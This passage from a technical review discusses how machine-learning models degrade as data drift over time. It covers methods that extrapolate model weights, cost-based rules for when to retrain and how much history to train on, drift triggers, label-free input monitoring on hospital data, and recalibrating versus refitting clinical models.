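For example, a weight might be 1.0 after pretraining, 1.5 after fine-tuning on the 2015 task, and 1.1 and 1.3 in the language models for 2015 and 2020. If every α is 1, the weight's estimated value for the 2020 task is 1.0 + 0.5 + (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.7.

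The updated models did better on later years for tweets and news summaries, with larger gains at wider time gaps. But the researchers tried 324 combinations of the three coefficients for each target year and reported the best one, and choosing it requires labels from that year. On tweets, the smallest model gained nothing, and the middle-sized one did worse than the old model in 2016 and 2017. Changing only the coefficient α₁, with no new text, could also improve scores on later years, so some of the gain is unrelated to the text's date.

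### Extrapolating the model's own change

Other methods try to predict the future model from past data alone. Gradient interpolation (GI) uses a network f(x, t) that takes the date as an input. During training, it requires a straight-line projection from a slightly earlier date to be correct as well:

f(x, t) ≈ f(x, t − δ) + δ · ∂f(x, t − δ)/∂t

DRAIN treats a model's weights in successive periods as a sequence and uses a recurrent network to generate the next set. Koodos does this in continuous time, so the periods need not be evenly spaced. FreKoo separates long-term trends from cycles.

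These methods work best on small problems. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GI had the highest average on the yearbook portraits, at 96.4% against 88.5% for standard training, but took about ten times as long to train. On satellite images they could run only a reduced version, which scored 50.8% against 59.8%. DRAIN scored 94.7% on the portraits, the same as ordinary training in date order.

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested a simpler form of extrapolation on larger models. If a weight was 1.0 last year and is 1.2 now, the method predicts 1.4 for next year, or less with a smaller step. They also tested averaging past models. Neither method consistently beat the most recent model on news text or on four *Wild-Time* datasets. Slightly shrinking all of the most recent model's weights helped on news text but not on *Wild-Time*.

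Part of the problem is that very different weights can produce the same predictions. Two models trained separately on consecutive years may differ mostly because of their random starting points rather than because of changes over time. Starting each year's training from the previous year's weights reduces this problem but does not solve it. When Madaan and colleagues chose the step size using future data, the best value kept changing and was sometimes negative, meaning the best step was backwards.

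### Newer results against the 2022 verdict

The strongest challenge to the *Wild-Time* verdict is Temporal Experts Averaging, the method that Liu and colleagues propose. It works in four steps:

1. Train a base model on all past periods together.
2. Fine-tune it briefly on each period in turn, from newest to oldest, with SI limiting the changes, and save a version for each period.
3. Find the main directions in which the saved versions differ, and forecast where the next period's version would lie.
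4. Average the saved versions, with the most weight on those nearest the forecast.

It beat standard training on all seven datasets in the comparison and took a third longer on average. The table shows results for four of them. The splits differ from those in *Wild-Time*, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

| Model | Portraits | Satellite | Headlines | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.5 | 59.8 | 71.5 | 52.4 |
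| The same, then fine-tuned on the newest period | 95.4 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 54.6 |
| Temporal Experts Averaging | 96.0 | 62.5 | 72.1 | 55.2 |

On the portraits and arXiv titles, most of the gain comes from briefly fine-tuning on the newest period, which any team can do without a forecast. The rest of the method matters more on satellite images. Shuffling the order of the past periods lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on portraits and 1.6 on satellite images, so knowing the order adds roughly that much. The comparison does not report variation across random seeds, so the 0.6-point gain on headlines may be due to chance.

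Temporal Experts Averaging does not contradict the negative result of Madaan and colleagues because it starts from a model trained on all the past data at once, which keeps its versions close enough to average. Madaan and colleagues allowed access only to saved models and the newest data.

Extrapolation has also become cheap enough for large models. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, build on LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Their method, LoTiC, puts a small matrix between the two and lets only that matrix change with time:

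ΔW(t) = B · F(t) · A,  with F(t) = exp(tW) in the main version

For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, B and A contain 65,536 numbers and F(t) contains 64, so the method has far less to forecast than DRAIN. LoTiC outperformed standard training, fine-tuning on the last period, Temporal Experts Averaging and five other methods in 14 of 15 settings, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some of those settings use artificial data that change by a simple rule, such as two crescent-shaped classes that rotate over time. But LoTiC also ranked first in nine of the ten settings with real portraits, headlines, arXiv titles and news articles, so the blanket verdict of 2022 is out of date for gradual drift.

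Both new methods assume that change is smooth, so they can't prepare a model for an abrupt shift such as the switch to ICD-10.

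## Deciding when to retrain and how much history to use

A team that can get new labels has to decide how often to retrain and how far back its training data should go. Retraining requires computing power, as well as experts to collect and clean the data and deploy the model, and any new model brings risk, as Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) point out in *When to retrain a machine learning model*.

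### A rule for steady decay

Suppose a model loses s points of accuracy a month, each lost point costs a per month, and each retraining costs c. If the team retrains every τ months, the loss climbs from zero to sτ and averages sτ/2. The total monthly cost is

cost(τ) = asτ/2 + c/τ

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The cost is lowest where the two changes cancel, as/2 = c/τ², so the best interval is

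τ* = √(2c/(as))

For example, if a model loses half a point a month, each lost point costs $1,000 a month and retraining costs $9,000, the best interval is six months. The total cost is $3,000 a month, split equally between lost accuracy and retraining. Retraining every three months or every twelve would cost $3,750 a month, only 25% more, so rough estimates of a, s and c are good enough. Unlike a Stability Horizon, which depends on a chosen tolerance, this interval follows from the costs.

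The decay rate s should be the loss relative to a newly trained model, because retraining can't recover points lost to harder test data. Measured this way, Luu and colleagues' yearly losses were 7.72 points for classifying politicians' tweets by party and 0.26 for Yelp ratings. If costs were the same for both, the Yelp model could go √(7.72/0.26) ≈ 5.4 times as long between retrainings. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the yearly losses average over older and newer test data. On the latest reviews, the oldest Yelp model did as well as the newest, so ageing alone may never justify retraining it.

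The rule fails after an abrupt shift because the loss no longer depends on the model's age. If a new coding system lowers the example model's accuracy by ten points, keeping the old model costs an extra $10,000 a month, and retraining pays for itself within a month, provided there are enough new data to train on. Waiting for the scheduled date could prolong the loss by five months.

If accuracy decays steadily, delayed labels don't change the best retraining interval, but they do raise the cost. If labels take three months to arrive, even a newly trained model is three months out of date, and the team loses another 1.5 points, or $1,500 a month, however often it retrains. Getting labels sooner would then be worth more than retraining more often.

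Decay is also often uneven. News and forum classifiers lost much of their accuracy soon after the training period, partly because any deployed model has to handle events that its training data don't cover. A tester who divides the whole drop by the time elapsed will overestimate s and retrain too often. If the loss keeps growing but at an uneven rate, a more general rule is to retrain when the current monthly cost of lost accuracy reaches the average monthly cost since the last retraining, including the cost of retraining. In the example, both monthly costs are $3,000 at six months.

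### Fixed schedules

Many teams retrain more often than they need to. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) compares retraining intervals for sales forecasts and finds that point forecasts were at least as accurate with less frequent retraining. With weekly data, retraining every four weeks instead of every week cut costs by almost 75%, about what one would expect from a quarter as many retrainings.

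Other data change much faster. In their paper on *Modyn*, a system for managing retraining, Böther, Robroek and colleagues (2023) cite the food-delivery company GrubHub, whose purchase rate rose 20% when it retrained daily instead of weekly. Neither result shows how often the other business should retrain, but a team can compare schedules on its own past data by replaying the data in date order under each one.

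Such a replay must score each period with the model that would have been in use at the time. Böther and colleagues point out that scoring a period with the next model to finish training favours infrequent retraining. If a team trained only once, at the end, every period would be scored with a model already trained on that period's data.

### Triggers

A trigger starts retraining when something changes instead of on a fixed date. Böther and colleagues compared triggers with fixed schedules on the yearbook portraits. Each retraining fine-tuned the previous model on the portraits that had arrived since that model was trained. The drift triggers needed no labels, because they compared the image features of new portraits with those of earlier ones. The count for the five-year schedule is estimated from the length of the data.

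| Retraining rule | Retrainings | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 75 | 93.1 |
| Every three years | 26 | 92.8 |
| Every five years | about 15 | 92.4 |
| Drift score unusually high | 14 | 92.7 |
| Drift score above a fixed threshold | 8 | 90.1 |
| The same threshold, longer comparison window | 3 | 88 |

Retraining every year instead of every three years took 49 more retrainings and gained 0.3 points. The best drift trigger beat the five-year schedule by 0.3 points with about as many retrainings, so most of the saving came from retraining less often and only a little from choosing better dates.

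That trigger fired when the drift score was in the top 5% of the previous 15 scores, so the user didn't have to choose a threshold. But it also fires when nothing has changed. The newest of 16 scores in random order has a 1 in 16 chance of being the highest, so a team that checks weekly would retrain about three times a year even on stable data.

When labels arrive quickly, a team can monitor accuracy directly. On the portraits, retraining when accuracy fell to 80% produced a better model than retraining at 85%, perhaps because the slightly later start provided more portraits from the new period to learn from. After an abrupt shift, a team that retrains at the first alarm could likewise have too little new data, and may need to retrain again soon afterwards.

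The choice of threshold matters even more on arXiv titles, where a trigger set at 75% accuracy fired 154 times and one set at 70% fired 12 times, probably because new models often scored below 75% too. If the best achievable accuracy is 74%, a 75% threshold triggers retraining at every check. A better trigger would use the estimated accuracy gap between the deployed model and a newly trained one, which a team can measure from time to time by training a new model without deploying it.

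### Triggers that count the cost

Detectors such as ADWIN signal changes in the data without considering the cost of retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposes rules that consider both this cost and which predictions people ask for. If the prices of studio flats change but an estate agent's customers ask only about mansions, retraining will hardly help those customers. The paper's "staleness cost" therefore measures the model's errors on recent labelled examples, giving the most weight to examples that resemble current requests. It then subtracts the same measure computed on the model's training data.

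They tested three rules, each tuned on an earlier part of the data. The first retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, the second when the cost accumulated since the last retraining passes a threshold, and the third at a fixed interval. The table gives each rule's extra cost relative to the cheapest sequence of decisions in hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining prices.

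| Rule | Electricity prices, extra cost | Accuracy | Flight delays, extra cost | Accuracy | Forest cover, extra cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current cost | 8% | 0.68 | 6% | 0.60 | 26% | 0.66 |
| Accumulated cost | 40% | 0.69 | 5% | 0.60 | 28% | 0.70 |
| Tuned fixed interval | 64% | 0.70 | 5% | 0.60 | 38% | 0.67 |
| ADWIN | 286% | 0.72 | 86% | 0.62 | 74% | 0.80 |
| Never retrain | 17% | 0.64 | 141% | 0.54 | 189% | 0.53 |

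On these averages, ADWIN was more accurate than the cost-aware rules on all three datasets, although the paper's abstract describes the rules as more accurate than the drift detectors. The advantage of the rules is their lower cost. On flight delays they retrained about as often as ADWIN on average (24 to 28 times, compared with 24), but they retrained more when the retraining cost was low and less when it was high, while ADWIN did not take that cost into account.

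The comparison also favours the new rules, because Mahadevan and Mathioudakis calculate the total cost from their own staleness cost, which those rules minimise, rather than from the models' errors. Still, the fixed interval did as well as the other two rules on flight delays. It did much worse than them on electricity prices, where its total cost was higher than that of never retraining. Retraining on a fixed schedule seems adequate when drift is regular, but wasteful when drift is irregular.

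Another rule in the same tests is to retrain only when the staleness cost of the current batch reaches the price of retraining. This waits too long, because under steady decay the best time to retrain is when the staleness cost accumulated since the last retraining equals that price (asτ²/2 = c). In the earlier example, with monthly batches, accuracy would have to fall nine points before the rule triggered retraining. That takes 18 months and raises the average cost from $3,000 to $5,000 a month. On all three real datasets, this rule led to less frequent retraining than the hindsight optimum.

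Regol and colleagues object that the staleness cost assumes the task's difficulty stays constant. Their method fits a small regression to past scores in the train-test matrix, then forecasts how well the current model and models not yet trained will perform. It accounts for the forecasts' uncertainty because a team usually has only 10 to 20 past models to learn from. They report that it consistently beat existing methods on seven datasets.

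They also prove an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over T periods:

r ≤ T − √(α/L)

Here α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period, and L is the most that one extra period of newer data can change the error rate. In the running example, α is 0.09 and L is 0.005, so the limit for a year is seven retrainings, far above the one or two that the simple rule gives. The limit is more useful for showing when a short-lived model needs no retraining. Over five months it is 0.8, and since this is less than one, the model should not be retrained.

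### How long a history to use

A longer history gives the model more examples but makes the average example more out of date. Theory from the 1990s describes this trade-off, and Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace it to work by Bartlett, Helmbold, Long and Barve. Suppose examples arrive one at a time and the model trains on the latest r of them. Apart from constant factors, the extra error is at most

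error(r) ≈ √(d/r) + rΔ

The first term is the error from having too few examples. It grows with d, the VC dimension of the model family, which measures the family's complexity as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. The second term is the error from drift. If the distribution moves by at most Δ between consecutive examples, the oldest example in the window comes from a distribution at most about rΔ away from today's.

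Setting the derivative to zero gives √d/(2r^(3/2)) = Δ, so

r* = (d/(4Δ²))^(1/3)

The best window therefore scales as (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and the error at that window scales as (dΔ)^(1/3). Long showed in 1998 that a learner can achieve an error of this order, and no method can improve on that order in general.

Take d = 4 and Δ = 0.000001, and ignore the constant factors.

| Examples in window | Error from few examples | Error from drift | Total |
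|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 20,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.106 |

As with the retraining interval, using half or twice the best amount of history raises the error only slightly, but using ten times too much more than triples it. If drift became eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long and its error would double.

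Because r is a number of examples, a team that collects data faster should look back over a shorter time. If examples arrive twice as often and the world changes at the same speed, Δ halves. The best window then holds 59% more examples but covers 21% less time.

These formulas need a value for Δ, which nobody knows in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal avoid needing it by starting with the newest example and repeatedly doubling the window. At each step they compare the latest r examples with the latest 2r. They accept the longer window if no function in the family has clearly different averages on the two sets, and stop otherwise. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the error with the best window.

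The factor may be large. The comparison across a family of functions is also hard to compute for many kinds of model, though it has been worked out for binary classification and linear regression. A team with a neural network can instead train on several windows of past data and compare the resulting models on the newest labelled data.

### Recent data in practice

The formula implies that recent examples are better when the number of examples is fixed. Thomas and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model to identify the type of programming flaw behind a security vulnerability. Training on labeled examples from the latest year gave an average accuracy in the following year 2.63 points higher than training on the same number drawn from all earlier years. The latest year was better on average in all 20 combinations of year and number of examples. A team that pays for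 each new label should therefore label recent examples. The experiment doesn't show that the team should discard old labels it already has, because it compared training sets of equal size, and discarding labels would make the set smaller.

Thomas and colleagues also pretrained language models on web text from either the last five years or all years up to the cutoff. The five-year models usually predicted the next year's web text and PubMed abstracts better, but neither kind of model was clearly better on arXiv papers. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, however long its history, so the results are evidence about the drift term of the formula, not the whole trade-off. The arXiv result is consistent with slow drift in those papers, but the date of a web page may also matter little for predicting scientific papers.

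When they trained the finished models further on papers from a single year, the newest year was always the best choice for PubMed but only in 12 of 18 cases for arXiv. Choosing the year that gave the best results on current papers, instead of always using the newest, removed 87% of the avoidable loss on the next year's arXiv papers. They conclude that developers should sample old text less often rather than discard it.

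Work on replay supports keeping some old data. In replay, a team continues training its existing model on new data mixed with some old data. Garg and colleagues found that, for image–text models, this took about 2.5 times less computing than training from scratch each time. For language models, Li and colleagues used about 2.6 times less computing to roughly match the loss of models trained from scratch on general web text. These savings lower c, so under the interval rule the team would retrain about 1.6 times as often.

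How much old data to replay depends on the subject. Replaying old web pages helped Li and colleagues' models with mathematics and NumPy but not with PyTorch and Stack Overflow. The window formula predicts this difference if PyTorch and Stack Overflow change faster than the other two. A team whose model covers both kinds of subject could use a different share of old data for each.

### Forecasting the next score

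To decide whether retraining can wait, a team needs to know how well its current model will do next year. Benchmarks usually average results over all dates. Thomas and colleagues tested how well that average predicts later performance, compared with several forecasts, for 19 open models on 12 dated datasets. The table gives the average error of each prediction method in percentage points.

| Forecast of the next score | Yearly scores | Monthly scores |
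|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

As a forecast, the latest yearly score had 35% less error than the historical average. Monthly scores are noisier, so it helps to average them, with less weight on older ones. This method is almost as good as Chronos-2. Extending a straight line through yearly scores did worse than assuming no change, which is a reason to be cautious about any rule that assumes steady decay.

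A model's latest monthly score predicted the next month's score better than its historical average did, but was worse for picking the best model. Much of the latest score's advantage came from tracking changes that affected all models alike, such as an easy month, and these can't change a ranking. A team comparing its current model with a retrained one should therefore test both on the same recent examples, pooled over enough months to reduce noise.

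A team that chooses models by their average past results can also stay with a worse model for years. On arXiv titles, Llama-3.1-70B had the best historical average in all 11 test years, although Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on was the best model in ten of them.

### Monitoring without labels

When labels are slow or expensive, a team can still monitor the inputs. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes in the inputs correspond to changes in performance. They used 239,246 hospital admissions from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, with diagnosis and procedure codes grouped into broad chapters. They measured how much the inputs differed between years and sorted the years into two clusters. Separately, they trained a model on each year to predict death in hospital, tested it on every year,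 and clustered the years by those scores.

The inputs split into two periods, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, and the random forests' recall split one year earlier. Models did better on years from the same side of the switch to ICD-10 as their training data, which is the block pattern an abrupt shift produces. This suggests that the code change contributed to the performance drop on the *Wild-Time* version of the mortality task, which uses the same database.

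The match between the clusters was statistically significant, but the test treats the 12 years as independent. Any two quantities that drift steadily over time would probably also split into early and late years and appear to match. The dates are also uncertain by up to a year, although Fernández-Narro and colleagues reached the same main conclusions with the original three-year blocks.

More importantly, they analysed all the years together, after the event, whereas an early warning can use only the data available before the scores fall. A proper test would run the method year by year and count both the drops it predicted and its false alarms. The study is good evidence that a large coding change shows up in unlabelled data, but it doesn't yet show that the method can predict when a model will fail.

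Input monitoring raises false alarms because many changes in the inputs don't affect a model's accuracy. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 40% to 41%, a comparison of two groups of 100,000 patients will find a highly significant difference, even if the model is equally accurate for all ages. In their commentary on clinical models, Davis and colleagues say that a model may not need updating until changes in its inputs affect its accuracy in a way that matters to patients.

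Concept drift, by contrast, can go unnoticed because the inputs may stay the same. If a new drug halves deaths among the same kinds of patient, checks that use only unlabelled data can't detect the change. Even a small random sample of labelled cases can help. If accuracy is 90%, a sample of 400 estimates it with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The sample must be random because if staff label only the cases the model flagged, they will miss its errors among the rest.

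Input checks are most useful for faults that need repair instead of retraining, such as a missing laboratory feed, a new unit of measurement or an unknown code. The inputs often show the cause of these faults directly.

### Recalibrating or refitting a clinical model

Clinical teams can recalibrate a model with less work than full retraining. Recalibration keeps the old model and corrects its predicted risks with the intercept and slope of a calibration line fitted to recent patients. As long as the slope is positive, the order of patients by predicted risk stays the same, so AUROC does not change. Recalibration is enough when a model still ranks patients as well as a new one would but predicts too many or too few cases, as with the kidney-injury models for US veterans. It cannot correct the outdated ranking of patients in the intensive-care sepsis model, but refitting the whole model on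 recent data might.

Davis and colleagues warn against refitting by default. Refitting discards what the old model had learned, can overfit when recent patients are few, and may do no better than recalibration. The window formula helps explain why, since recalibration estimates only two numbers and so needs far fewer patients, who can be more recent. If a full model were 1,000 times as complex, its best window would be ten times as long. So a hospital could recalibrate every year on that year's patients and refit less often on a longer history.

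To choose between them, a team can fit both versions on the same recent patients and compare them on later ones. Davis and colleagues note that existing formal procedures for this choice test for statistically significant improvements, which may be too small to matter in care. The comparison should therefore focus on risks near the threshold at which doctors act.

Neither method corrects for outcomes that the model itself has changed. Adjusting only the intercept at least keeps successfully treated patients at the top of the list, but refitting may not.

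When a model is used to compare the quality of care between hospitals, Davis and colleagues recommend maintaining it centrally rather than letting each hospital update it. If a hospital prevents a fifth of its expected readmissions and then recalibrates the model on its own patients, the expected number falls to match the actual one, and the comparison no longer shows the improvement.
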